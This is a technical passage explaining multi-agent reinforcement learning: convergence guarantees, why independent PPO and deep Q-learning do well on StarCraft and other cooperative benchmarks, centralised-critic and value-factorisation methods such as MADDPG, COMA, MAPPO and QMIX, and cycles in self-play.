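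Independent learners that converge to an equilibrium may not reach the best one. In the climbing game, where all players receive the same payoff, they can settle on an equilibrium with a payoff of 7 even though another has a payoff of 11.

Weakly acyclic games are a broader class. From any deterministic joint policy, some sequence of best responses, with one agent switching at a time, leads to an equilibrium, though other sequences may cycle. Gürdal Arslan and Serdar Yüksel gave an algorithm for such games in 2017. It trains in long phases, during which every agent keeps its policy fixed apart from occasional exploration, so each one faces a nearly stationary problem that Q-learning can solve. At the end of a phase, each agent either switches to a best response or, with some probability, keeps its old policy.

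That inertia matters because two drivers on the same road who both switch will meet again on the other road. If each stays put half the time, exactly one of them switches with probability one half, so they need two phases on average to separate. With long enough phases, the agents reach an equilibrium with a probability as close to 1 as the designer wants. But they must all start and end their phases together, which Sayin and colleagues' learners do not need to do.

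### Guarantees by class of game

| Class of game and method | What each learner needs | What converges | To what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum, one state: no-regret rules | Its own payoffs | Average policies | Nash equilibrium |
| Zero-sum, one state: optimistic gradient | The exact payoff of each of its actions | Latest policies | Nash equilibrium |
| Zero-sum Markov: policy gradient at two speeds | State, own actions and rewards, and agreement on who is slow | The slow player's policies, on average over training | That player's side of an approximate Nash equilibrium |
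| Zero-sum Markov: Q-learning with slow state values | State, own actions and rewards | Latest policies | Nash equilibrium, with no stated rate |
| Markov potential games, including common-payoff: policy gradient | Its own gradient, and small enough steps | Latest policies | A Nash equilibrium, not always the best |
| Weakly acyclic Markov games: Q-learning in phases | State, own actions and rewards, and a shared timetable | Policies at the ends of phases | A deterministic Nash equilibrium, with high probability |
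| General-sum, one state: no-regret rules | Its own payoffs | The record of joint play | The set of coarse correlated equilibria |
| General-sum Markov: V-learning | State, own actions and rewards, and shared random draws after training | A distribution over past policies | Approximate coarse correlated equilibrium |
| General-sum Markov: layered optimistic learning | Exact Q-values for its own actions, or its own play if all states are easy to reach | The record of joint policies, in time exponential in the episode's length | Approximate coarse correlated equilibrium |
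| Any finite one-shot game: randomised search | Its own past payoffs | Latest policies | A Nash equilibrium, after a potentially enormous time |

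## Why independent PPO and independent deep Q-learning often work

Independent learners that use neural networks and each see only part of a game often do well in practice, though none of the guarantees in the table above covers them. The two most common are independent deep Q-learning and independent PPO. In independent PPO, each agent trains its own policy using a critic, a second network that predicts future reward from that agent's observations alone.

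### The experiments

In 2015 Ardi Tampuu and colleagues had two deep Q-networks play Pong, each treating the other as part of the environment. When the player who scored gained a point and the other lost one, the networks learned to win rallies. When both lost a point whenever the ball went out, they learned to keep it in play.

Most later evidence comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small StarCraft II battles in which each agent controls one unit and sees only its surroundings. All agents receive the same reward, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. QMIX, which combines the agents' Q-values into one value for the team and trains them together, was the leading method on these battles. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) found that independent PPO beat QMIX on three of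 the hardest battles. It also beat MAPPO, a version of PPO whose critic sees the whole battlefield during training. On a map called "corridor", where six units hold a narrow passage against 24, independent PPO won 80 per cent of games after 10 million steps. MAPPO won none, according to scores taken from a concurrent benchmark.

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, tuned MAPPO themselves and got 100 per cent on the same map. An algorithm's implementation and tuning can evidently matter more than its critic's input. They ran each method six times on each of 23 battles, and independent PPO's median win rate matched or beat QMIX's on 21 of them. The table gives median win rates in per cent for five of the harder battles. For MAPPO, it shows the better result from two critic inputs.

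| Battle | Independent PPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 87.5 | 89.1 | 75.8 |
| 10 marines against 11 | 93.0 | 96.9 | 95.3 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 69.5 | 93.8 | 39.1 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 84.4 | 88.3 | 9.4 |
| "Corridor", 6 against 24 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 84.4 |

Yu and colleagues also tested six scoring drills in a football simulator. Every player sees the full state, so independent PPO and MAPPO are the same algorithm. This algorithm scored in 66 to 95 per cent of attempts, depending on the drill, while QMIX scored in 3 to 16 per cent.

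*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* compared nine algorithms on 25 tasks, with five runs each. The algorithms included independent Q-learning, independent PPO and independent A2C, a policy-gradient method that has a critic but no clipping and uses each batch of experience for only one update. The tasks included a warehouse where robots fetch shelves and a grid where agents gather food. The table gives the highest average return each method reached. Returns are on a different scale in each environment.

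| Task | Independent Q-learning | Independent A2C | Independent PPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny warehouse, 4 robots | 0.72 | 26.34 | 31.82 | 49.42 | 0.30 |
| Small warehouse, 4 robots | 0.14 | 6.54 | 19.78 | 27.00 | 0.06 |
| Foraging, 3 agents, 5 items | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| StarCraft, 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 21.15 | 4.42 | 19.36 | 18.17 | 16.04 |

Independent Q-learning scored highest of the nine algorithms in the StarCraft battle but learned almost nothing in the warehouse. Independent PPO was more dependable, though it was not always the best independent learner.

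### A shared payoff and small steps

The agents in these cooperative tasks share one reward, so an update that improves the team's result cannot hurt a teammate. Policy gradient also provably converges in common-payoff games when its steps are small enough. But each agent evaluates its update against its partners' old policies while the partners are also changing, so an update that looks like an improvement may not be one.

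In the left–right game, which pays 10 for matching choices and 0 otherwise, suppose agent A goes left with probability 0.6 and agent B with probability 0.4. They earn 4.8 on average. A gains by going left less often and B by going left more often. If only one of them shifts its probability by d, the team gains 2d. If both do, the new average is:

4.8 + 4d − 20d²

The last term is the reward lost because the agents move at the same time. With d = 0.05, the team earns 4.95. With d = 0.3, each agent expects to add 0.6, but because both move, they swap sides and the team earns 4.2.

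PPO's clipping limits such overshooting. With a clipping range of ε = 0.1, agent A has no further incentive to lower its probability of going left once that probability has fallen from 0.6 to 0.54, and the team gains 0.17 if B moves equally far. With ε = 0.5, the incentive lasts until the probability reaches 0.3, and the team loses 0.6 if B again moves equally far.

Experiments show that clipping matters. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues removed it from independent PPO, and performance was poor on all six battles they studied. Lowering the learning rate did not restore performance, so clipping does more than slow learning down. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO often did worse with a clipping range of 0.2 or more, and that it did worse on hard battles when it trained on each batch of data 15 times instead of 5 or 10. They suggest that smaller updates make each agent's environment change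 more slowly.

Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, tried to turn this idea into a guarantee. They measure how far a policy moves by its total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in its action probabilities. Moving from 50–50 to 60–40 is a distance of 0.1. Let α be the total distance that all N agents' policies move in one update, averaged over states. Let ξ be the most by which any action can be better or worse than the policy's average. If agent k's policy changes from π_k to π′_k while the others also update, its expected return J satisfies:

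J(π′_k) − J(π_k) ≥ 1/(1 − γ) · [ Σ U_k(π′_j) − 2Nγξα / (1 − γ) ]

The sum is over all agents j, and U_k(π′_j) is the estimated gain from agent j's update in the states that agent k visits. The second term accounts for the harm that the agents could do by updating simultaneously.

If clipping keeps every probability within a factor of 1 + ε of its old value, each policy moves by at most ε, so α is at most Nε. To guarantee that α stays below 1, ε must be below 0.1 with ten agents and below 0.04 with 25. The penalty also depends directly on N, so at a fixed clipping range it can grow with the square of the number of agents.

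Sun and colleagues conclude that small enough updates guarantee improvement, but their formula does not support this at ordinary discount factors. The estimated gains total at most 2ξα, because each unit of probability moves from an action no worse than −ξ to one no better than +ξ. The penalty is Nγ / (1 − γ) times that maximum, or 495 times for five agents and γ = 0.99. The bound can guarantee improvement only if γ is below 1 / (N + 1), which is about 0.17 for five agents. Smaller updates do not help, because the maximum gain and the penalty are both proportional to α. In the corresponding bound for a single learner, the penalty contains α², so it becomes negligible relative to the gains as the updates shrink.

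The experiments in the same paper support clipping more strongly. With ε = 0.1, the total movement of the policies grew almost in proportion to the number of agents, and returns on four maps were consistently higher than with looser clipping. With ε = 0.5 or 1, learning stalled early, especially in battles with 10 or 27 agents. With ε = 0.01, the updates were too small to improve the policies much in battles with five or eight agents. Clipping the probability of the whole joint action worked better still. When agents are clipped separately, 27 agents can each make their chosen action 1.1 times as likely, which makes their joint action 13 times as likely.

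These experiments cannot show how much of the benefit comes from making the other agents' behavior more stable, because clipping also helps PPO when a single agent is training. Clipping is also not always necessary, since independent A2C doesn't use it and beat independent PPO on the foraging task.

### Fresh data and shared networks

PPO and A2C learn from recent play and then discard it, whereas deep Q-learning also trains on old play from its replay buffer. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* attributes independent Q-learning's poor results on tasks that need close coordination to this old data. The foraging results fit this explanation, since PPO and A2C did far better than Q-learning on those tasks.

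Sparse rewards are another likely cause of the warehouse results. Robots in the warehouse earn a reward only after a long correct sequence of moves, and the benchmark's researchers suspect that Q-learning methods get too few rewards to learn from. QMIX also failed there, even though it trains all the agents together. The comparison gave the methods that use fresh data ten times as many steps, 40 million against 4 million in the warehouse, to make up for not reusing data. In the StarCraft battles that Foerster and colleagues studied, independent Q-learners did worse without a replay buffer than with one. Stale data is therefore at most part of why independent PPO does better.

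In most of these experiments, all the agents also share one neural network. Each agent chooses actions from its own observations, but the network learns from everyone's experience, so five agents supply five times as much data as one. The network usually receives the agent's number as an input, which lets agents take different roles. Without that input, two drivers who need to take different roads would each have to choose at random, and they would succeed half the time.

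Sharing a network is a mild form of centralised training, and Schroeder de Witt and colleagues acknowledge that it is the only form their independent learners use. The nine-algorithm benchmark ran every method with and without sharing. On average, sharing raised returns everywhere except in the matrix games, but these average differences did not look statistically significant. The gains were larger in individual tasks with rare rewards, as one would expect if the main benefit is extra data. The comparison does not isolate the other possible benefit, that agents with a shared network change in similar ways, so each is more predictable to the others.

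### How forgiving the battles are

Success on the StarCraft battles may require little reaction to other agents. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) trained policies that saw only the time step and the agent's number, so they could only replay a memorised sequence of moves. On several maps they did as well as policies that could see the battle, and training failed to produce a good policy on only four maps. The battles start with the same units in the same places every time, so a sequence that wins once will usually win again.

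This cannot explain all of independent PPO's success. The blind policies failed on four maps, including all three hard maps where Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that independent PPO outperformed QMIX.

SMACv2 is a revised set of battles with random units and starting positions. Ellis and colleagues ran each method three times for 10 million steps. The blind policy failed on every map. Independent PPO and MAPPO performed almost identically, so giving the critic a view of the whole battlefield during training still helped little. QMIX did better than both on most maps, usually by a small margin. Every method won few games when outnumbered.

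They also designed a harder variant in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it afterwards, so teammates have to infer where it is. QMIX and MAPPO both performed poorly on this variant, but the researchers did not test independent PPO.

More recent work suggests that the StarCraft rankings do not carry over to other tasks. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 algorithms on purely cooperative tasks such as cooking together, opening a series of locked rooms and keeping a ball in play. Many of the algorithms that lead on StarCraft and football did worse than older, standard methods. None of the 11 is an independent learner, so the study does not show whether independent PPO would keep up on these tasks.

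### Competition with hidden information

Shared rewards cannot explain why independent learners succeed in zero-sum games, where ordinary policy gradient tends to cycle. Because of this cycling, many researchers dismissed self-play PPO for games with hidden information and developed deep-learning versions of methods with convergence guarantees, such as fictitious play.

Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested this judgement in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* with 7,000 training runs on five games. These were Liar's Dice and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and a small form of the board game Hex in which players cannot see their opponent's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million information states, the distinct situations that a player can tell apart. Earlier studies often relied on a simplified poker game with 936 information states.

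The researchers compared seven algorithms. Three were general policy-gradient methods: PPO, a variant called PPG, and magnetic mirror descent. The other four were designed for games and included neural versions of fictitious play and the method behind DeepMind's Stratego program. For each algorithm and game, the researchers ran 50 settings three times each, then reran the best five with ten new random seeds. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

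Exploitability here is the average result of a perfect opponent that plays half its games on each side, and it was computed exactly. A score of 1 means the policy loses every game to that opponent. The three general methods did about equally well. None of the four specialised methods outperformed them, and some failed badly. In the four hidden-board games, about half of the settings tried for PSRO, which trains a growing population of policies, had an exploitability of 0.99 or more.

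PPO's success depended on a strong entropy bonus, which rewards random play and can turn an outward spiral into an inward one. On average, the best weights were between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular libraries range from 0 to 0.01. Earlier studies may therefore have dismissed PPO because they ran it with settings suited to single-agent tasks.

Magnetic mirror descent makes the role of each ingredient explicit. At each update it chooses the policy π that maximises:

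Σ π(a) · q(a) − τ · KL(π, ρ) − (1/h) · KL(π, π_t)

Here q(a) is the value of action a, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy ρ with strength τ. If ρ is uniformly random, this works like an entropy bonus. The third term keeps the new policy close to the current one, π_t, and does so more strongly when the step size h is smaller. PPO's entropy bonus and clipping have roughly the same two effects, so Rudolph and colleagues expected PPO to work too.

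Even these policies were well short of equilibrium. In a check of their code, the researchers trained magnetic mirror descent for 10 million steps and estimated its exploitability at 0.14 in one version of hidden tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in one version of hidden Hex. In a game without draws, 0.20 means that the best possible opponent wins 60 per cent of the time. A method that stores the whole strategy in a table reached about 0.0004 and 0.001 in the same games.

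The study has other limits, most of which the researchers state themselves. Four of the five games are similar, and the study included only one version of each specialised approach, although dozens exist. Exploitability still seemed to be falling at 10 million steps, so longer training might change the ranking. PPO used one network for both sides, so the result may not hold for two separate learners. The researchers also used exact exploitability to choose the settings, which nobody can compute for a game the size of Stratego.

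### Remaining failures

Independent learners still struggle when a good action is rewarded only if other agents cooperate. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested independent PPO on a hunting task in which agents lose 2 points if too few of them join an attack. Like many other methods, it failed by learning to avoid the attack. Independent learners fail the same way in the climbing game, where training the agents together does not reliably help either.

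This problem seldom appears in the StarCraft battles, and the reason is uncertain. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that agents that act over many steps can split a difficult joint decision into easier ones. For instance, if one unit starts firing at an enemy, the others can join in.

Hidden information is a second difficulty for independent learners, at least when there are many agents. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can communicate only through limited hints and their choice of plays. Yu and colleagues gave MAPPO's critic each player's own cards during training, while independent PPO's critic received only what the player could see.

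| Players | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.00 | 23.89 |
| 3 | 23.25 | 23.77 |
| 4 | 22.52 | 23.57 |
| 5 | 20.75 | 23.04 |

The two methods are level with two players, but independent PPO is more than two points behind with five.

### What a high score says about convergence

A high benchmark score shows that training produced a good policy at some point, but not that learning converges. The nine-algorithm benchmark reports each method's best average return at any point in training, so a method that peaks and then collapses can score as well as one that settles. For this reason it also reports the average over all of training. Yu and colleagues instead used the last ten evaluations of each run, but took the median of six runs, which would stay the same even if the two worst runs had failed completely. Independent PPO had a median of 84.4 per cent in the hydralisk battle with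 a standard deviation of 33 points, so at least one run must have gone much worse.

Steady returns do not prove that the policies have settled. For example, two agents that switch together from left–left to right–right earn 10 before and after. In zero-sum games, average payoffs can stay at the equilibrium value while both players' policies cycle.

The StarCraft enemy is also a fixed program, so a win rate against it is weak evidence of how a policy would do against an opponent that adapts, as Littman's soccer experiment showed.

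A direct test is to freeze the trained policies and look for a better response. Adalat and colleagues do this with a limited search. Rudolph and colleagues calculate the best response exactly, which takes 30 to 90 seconds because their games are small.

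## Centralised training with decentralised execution

Many multi-agent systems learn in a simulator, where the training program can record what every agent observes and does. After training, each agent must act on its own observations. Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) uses the extra information during training. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, notes that nobody has formally defined the term, and applies it to any method that learns from information the agents will lack when they act. The idea goes back to 1950s research on teams, in which a planner works out a strategy for the whole team and gives each member a part. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls CTDE the dominant approach to cooperative multi-agent learning.

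### What stays fixed and what still moves

An independent learner's transition probabilities drift because they average over the other agents' changing choices. If the learner knows those choices, it has nothing to average over. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, base their method on this identity:

P(s′ | s, a_1, …, a_N, π_1, …, π_N) = P(s′ | s, a_1, …, a_N)

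Given the state and everyone's actions, the policies that produced those actions make no difference to the next state, or to the reward.

A critic that takes every agent's action as input can therefore learn from old data. In matching pennies, a replay buffer with a half-and-half mixture of old opponents made heads and tails look equally good to an independent learner. A centralised critic trained on the same buffer learns that a match earns 1 and a mismatch loses 1, which is true against any opponent.

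The value of a joint action also depends on what the agents do afterwards, which still changes as they learn. Suppose a joint action gives no immediate reward and leads to the left–right game, where matching gives a reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, that action is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 while both agents choose left or right with equal probability, and 9 once they have learned to match. Minimax-Q avoids this drift because it values the next state by what the learner can guarantee there, whereas a centralised critic values it by what the agents currently do.

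Each agent's best policy also keeps changing as the others learn. If agent A goes left with probability p and agent B with probability q, the slope of their average reward with respect to p is 10(2q − 1). The slope is +2 when q = 0.6 and −2 when q = 0.4, so the direction in which A should change p reverses as B learns, even if A's critic has all four payoffs exactly right. The statement in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) that CTDE "resolves non-stationarity during training" is true of the transitions and immediate rewards, but not of the values or the policies.

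### Centralised critics

In actor–critic methods, each agent's policy, or actor, follows a gradient that its critic helps to estimate. With a centralised critic, the gradient for agent i is:

average of ∇ log π_i(a_i | h_i) · Q(h, a)

Here h_i is agent i's history, everything it has observed and done so far, h is all the agents' histories, and a is the joint action. The term ∇ log π_i(a_i | h_i) is the direction in the actor's parameters that makes a_i more likely. An independent actor uses its own Q_i(h_i, a_i) instead of the centralised critic. In both cases, the agent needs only its actor after training.

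Lowe and colleagues' algorithm is called MADDPG, short for multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient. Each agent has its own centralised critic, so the agents' rewards can differ. Agent i's critic learns towards the target:

r_i + γ · Q_i(x′, a′_1, …, a′_N)

Here x′ is the information available to the critic at the next step, such as all the agents' observations, and a′_j is the action agent j's policy would now choose. A slightly delayed copy of each policy supplies these actions, to keep training steady. Training therefore requires every agent's policy, or a learned model of it.

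In one test, a speaker knew which of three coloured landmarks was the target and could send messages to a listener, who had to walk to it. MADDPG's listener reached the target 84.0 per cent of the time. Listeners trained with independent versions of the same method and of deep Q-learning reached it 32.0 and 24.8 per cent of the time, and learned to ignore the speaker and walk to the middle of the landmarks. Lowe and colleagues suspect that the independent learners' feedback was too inconsistent, since a speaker who sends the right message still loses reward if the listener goes the wrong way.

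MADDPG still uses some stale data. Its critic update takes next actions from recent policies, but its actor update takes the other agents' actions from the replay buffer. In the matching pennies example, the actor would again respond to a half-and-half mixture of old opponents. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes a later method, FACMAC, that takes these actions from the current policies.

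COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, addresses a different problem, which is how to share out credit for a common reward. It compares the joint action's value with the average value of the alternatives open to one agent, while keeping the other agents' actions fixed:

A_i(h, a) = Q(h, a) − Σ π_i(b | h_i) · Q(h, b, a_others)

The sum is over agent i's own actions b. In the climbing game, suppose A plays a2 and B plays b1, and they earn 6. Against b1, A's three actions earn −30, 7 and 6. If A chooses among them with equal probability, the average is −5.7, so A's credit for a2 is 6 − (−5.7) = 11.7. Subtracting the average makes the gradient less noisy without changing its expected direction.

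MAPPO extends PPO, and its critic estimates the value V(h) of the agents' situation. The advantage A of a step is r + γV(h′) − V(h), and each agent maximises PPO's clipped objective:

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here ρ is the new probability of the agent's action divided by the old one. MAPPO's critic does not take the agents' actions as input, so Lowe and colleagues' identity does not apply to it. In the left–right game, V rises from 5 to 10 as the agents learn to match, even though the payoffs never change. The identity therefore cannot explain MAPPO's success. The September 2026 revision of Amato's introduction describes MAPPO as the most widely used centralised-critic method, while newer methods have largely displaced MADDPG and COMA.

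### Splitting the team's value

Q-learning has no separate actor, so a centralised Q-function would leave the agents unable to choose actions on their own. Value factorisation solves this by building the team's Q-function out of one function per agent. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, used a sum:

Q(h, a) ≈ Σ Q_i(h_i, a_i)

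This method, called VDN, trains the sum towards the team's reward plus the discounted sum of each agent's highest next value. Ten agents with five actions each compare 50 values, instead of one for each of the 9,765,625 joint actions. After training, each agent keeps its own Q_i and picks the action with the highest value.

*QMIX* (2018) replaced the sum with a neural network, f_s, that can combine the agents' values in more complicated ways depending on the state s:

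Q_tot = f_s(Q_1, …, Q_N), where ∂f_s / ∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

Under this condition, raising one agent's value never lowers the team's value, Q_tot. The network meets the condition by using only non-negative weights. If each agent picks its own best action, the resulting joint action therefore has the highest Q_tot, a property called Individual-Global-Max.

The condition also fixes the order of each agent's actions, whatever the others do, as *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out. Many games break that rule. Here is a small one, in which both agents receive the same payoff:

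| | B: left | B: right |
|---|---|---|
| A: left | 10 | 0 |
| A: right | 0 | 6 |

A prefers left if B goes left, and right if B goes right, so no monotonic function can reproduce the table. If each agent currently goes right 90 per cent of the time, they play right–right in 81 per cent of rounds, each kind of mismatch in 9 per cent, and left–left in 1 per cent. The monotonic function with the smallest average squared error ranks right above left for both agents. It gives right–right its correct value of 6, but it cannot give left–left a higher value than a mismatch, so it gives the three remaining cells their weighted average, 0.1 / 0.19 ≈ 0.53. Its error is 0.95. Ranking left above right would give left–left its correct value of 10, but would lower the value of right–right to about 4.9, with an error of 5.3.

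The agents therefore keep choosing right and receiving a reward of 6, although they have seen left–left give 10. Independent learners would do the same, since left gives each of them 1 on average and right gives 5.4. A full table of joint Q-values would contain the value of 10 for left–left.

*Weighted QMIX* (2020) eases this problem by giving less weight to joint actions that seem worse than the current estimate. Some choice of weights always recovers the optimal policy, but Amato notes that the convergence argument covers only an idealised algorithm in a fully observable game. QPLEX, another successor, can in principle represent every Q-function with the Individual-Global-Max property, and Amato ranks it among the best-performing CTDE methods.

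Even the Individual-Global-Max property is too restrictive for some games. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied the XOR game, in which two agents earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. The best joint actions are 1–2 and 2–1. If one agent's values for actions 1 and 2 differ, at least one of these joint actions cannot have the highest value, although both earn 1. If each agent's values are tied, all four joint actions must have the same value. No factorisation with this property can therefore represent the payoffs. A factorisation that undervalued 2–1 could still lead the agents to play 1–2, so the inaccuracy need not reduce their reward.

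Sharing parameters is a bigger obstacle in this game. If both agents use the same policy and choose action 1 with probability p, they earn 2p(1 − p), which is at most 0.5. Fu and colleagues proved that policy gradient with separate policies can reach the optimum of 1.

They then tested a longer version of the problem, in which two agents must swap sides across a bridge that only one can cross at a time. The best possible score is −0.48. Policy gradient reached it with separate networks and with a shared network that received each agent's number as an input. Without the number, the shared network scored −0.64. QMIX averaged −1.18 and QPLEX −1.48, with large differences between the three runs of each.

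Separate networks are not better in general. The table gives the median win rates (%) that Fu and colleagues report for MAPPO in three StarCraft battles.

| Battle | Shared network with agent number | Shared network without it | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 marines against 6 | 89.1 | 35.3 | 44.4 |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 88.3 | 79.9 | 11.4 |
| "Corridor", 6 against 24 | 100.0 | 92.6 | 82.2 |

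Yu and colleagues cite the gap between the first and last columns as a reason for sharing networks in all their PPO experiments.

### Updating one agent at a time

Agents with a common reward can still spoil one another's updates by updating at the same time. In the left–right game, the two agents swapped sides and their average reward fell from 4.8 to 4.2. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) has the agents update in turn instead, each taking account of the changes already made. If A updates first and lowers p from 0.6 to 0.3 while q is still 0.4, the average reward rises to 5.4. B then improves the reward most by going left less often too, so it lowers q to 0.1 and the average reward rises to 6.6.

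The method relies on an identity that splits the advantage of a joint action into one term per agent:

A(s, a_1, …, a_N) = Σ A_j(s, a_1, …, a_j)

Each term A_j is the gain from agent j's action, given the actions of the agents before it in the order and averaged over those of the agents after it. In the same game, before any update, A's choice of right raises the team's expected payoff from 4.8 to 6, a gain of 1.2. B's choice of right then raises it to 10, a gain of 4. The two gains add up to the joint advantage of 5.2. Unlike QMIX's condition, this equality holds in every game.

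The two resulting algorithms are HATRPO, which limits how far each policy moves in an update, and HAPPO, which uses PPO's clipping. Neither requires the agents to share a network. Both reweight the existing data after each agent's update, so the next agent can learn without playing new games. In *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the agents update in a random order.

In theory, the team's return never falls from one round of updates to the next. Amato explains that this guarantee holds only if every agent observes the full state. He also notes that the agents converge to a Nash equilibrium, but possibly a poor one. In the climbing game, updating in turn would still leave agents stuck at a1–b1, earning 7 instead of 11.

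### Whether a centralised critic helps

In *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) tested the assumption that a centralised critic makes agents cooperate better and learn more steadily. They proved that once the critics have converged, centralised and decentralised critics give the actors the same gradient on average. The decentralised critic has already averaged over the other agents' behaviour, whereas with a centralised critic that averaging happens across the actor's updates.

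In the climbing game, a centralised critic soon learns that a0–b0 pays 11. But while B plays at random, the values used in A's updates for a0 still average −6.3, as they do for an independent learner. In 50 runs of each method, agents with a centralised critic and independent learners both settled on a2–b2, which pays 5. A single controller that chose both actions always found a0–b0.

Lyu and colleagues also proved that a centralised critic gives the actors gradients at least as noisy as decentralised critics do. In their example, two agents prepare breakfast, one choosing the food and the other the drink. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earns 1, and the other combinations earn nothing. If the second agent chooses milk or vodka at random, a decentralised critic values cereal at 1.5 in every update, while a centralised critic values it at 3 in half the updates and 0 in the other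 half.

Both proofs assume that the critics are up to date with the current policies. In practice, a decentralised critic's targets move whenever a partner's policy changes, so its estimates are more likely to be out of date. The choice between centralised and decentralised critics is therefore a trade-off between bias in the critic and noise in the actors. Off-policy learning probably favours the centralised critic more, because old data remains valid for it. This may help explain why MADDPG, which uses a replay buffer, beat its independent version so clearly in the speaker–listener task.

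In most of Lyu and colleagues' experiments, which generally used 20 runs per method, centralised and decentralised critics performed similarly. When they differed, the decentralised critic was usually steadier. In one task, two agents face two doors, one hiding treasure and the other a tiger, and can listen for noisy clues before opening one. The reward is 20 if they open the treasure door together and −100 if they open different doors. Agents with a centralised critic learned to stop listening and immediately open an agreed door. In another task, agents had to catch a moving target together, and centralised critics fell behind decentralised ones as the grid grew from 4 × 4 to 12 × 12.

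Another flaw of many centralised critics is that they use the true state but not the agents' histories. In the tiger task, such a critic can learn only two values, one for each position of the tiger. Its estimate doesn't rise after the agents have heard the tiger on the left ten times, so listening appears useless. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) proved in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that state-based critics can add both bias and noise. Amato notes that they can work well in the StarCraft battles, where agents see nearly everything that matters, and that critics that use both state and history are unbiased and often do best.

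### Opposed interests, other developers and unfamiliar partners

VDN, QMIX, COMA and HAPPO assume that the agents share a reward. MADDPG does not, but its critics don't prevent competitive learners from cycling. In the x · y game, both players know their exact payoffs and still spiral away from the equilibrium, so a more accurate critic would not stop this.

CTDE also needs someone with access to every agent during training. A firm that trains a pricing program cannot put its rivals' observations and policies into the critic. Lowe and colleagues showed that agents can instead learn models of one another's policies, and that these models worked as well as the real policies in the speaker–listener task. But each model learned from the other agent's observations and actions, and a competitor would be unlikely to share its observations. Without a central training phase, agents have to learn independently.

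Training together also does not prepare agents for partners they did not train with. Suppose two teams learn the XOR game separately, and one settles on 1–2 and the other on 2–1. Each team earns 1 in every round. If the first agent of one team then plays with the second agent of the other, they always choose the same action and earn nothing. The critics cannot reveal this failure because they have only evaluated agents playing with their own teammates.

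Lowe and colleagues warn that a competing agent can learn a strong policy by overfitting to its opponents, and that the policy may fail when those opponents change. They therefore trained an ensemble of two or three policies for each agent and picked one at random for each episode. Ensemble agents did better against single-policy opponents than single-policy agents did against ensemble opponents.

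## Self-play against past versions and populations

Overfitting to one opponent is also a problem in self-play, where a version that beats the latest opponent may lose to an earlier one. Suppose a learner starts by always playing rock, and each new version is a best response to the one before. Version 2 plays paper, version 3 plays scissors and version 4 plays rock again. Every version wins every game against its predecessor, so a developer who tracks only that score will think training is going perfectly, even though version 4 loses every game to version 2.

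### Ratings and cycles

Plain self-play relies on strength being transitive, meaning that if B beats A and C beats B, then C also beats A. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proved that any symmetric two-player zero-sum game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. If φ(v, w) is agent v's average result against agent w, then:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w) + c(v, w)

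Here f is a rating, and c averages to zero for every agent over all its opponents. The table gives the row agent's average result in an invented example, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| B | −0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0 |

Averaging each row gives ratings of 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C. Subtracting the rating differences leaves a rock-paper-scissors game with stakes of 0.5, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Self-play that starts at C moves to B, then to A, and then back to C, although C has the lowest rating. If the stakes were 0.3, A would beat both B and C, and self-play would stop at A.

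The ratings are also a poor guide to the equilibrium, which plays A and C each 47 per cent of the time and B 7 per cent. It plays C as often as A because C is the only agent that beats A.

When the cyclic part is absent, self-play has an advantage over training against a fixed opponent, because a copy of the learner is always an equal opponent. In the Elo rating system used in chess, the probability of winning is an S-shaped function of the rating difference. Once a learner wins 99.9 per cent of its games against a fixed opponent, a small gain in its rating changes that probability about 250 times less than it would against an equal opponent, so there is almost nothing to learn from.

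### The spinning top

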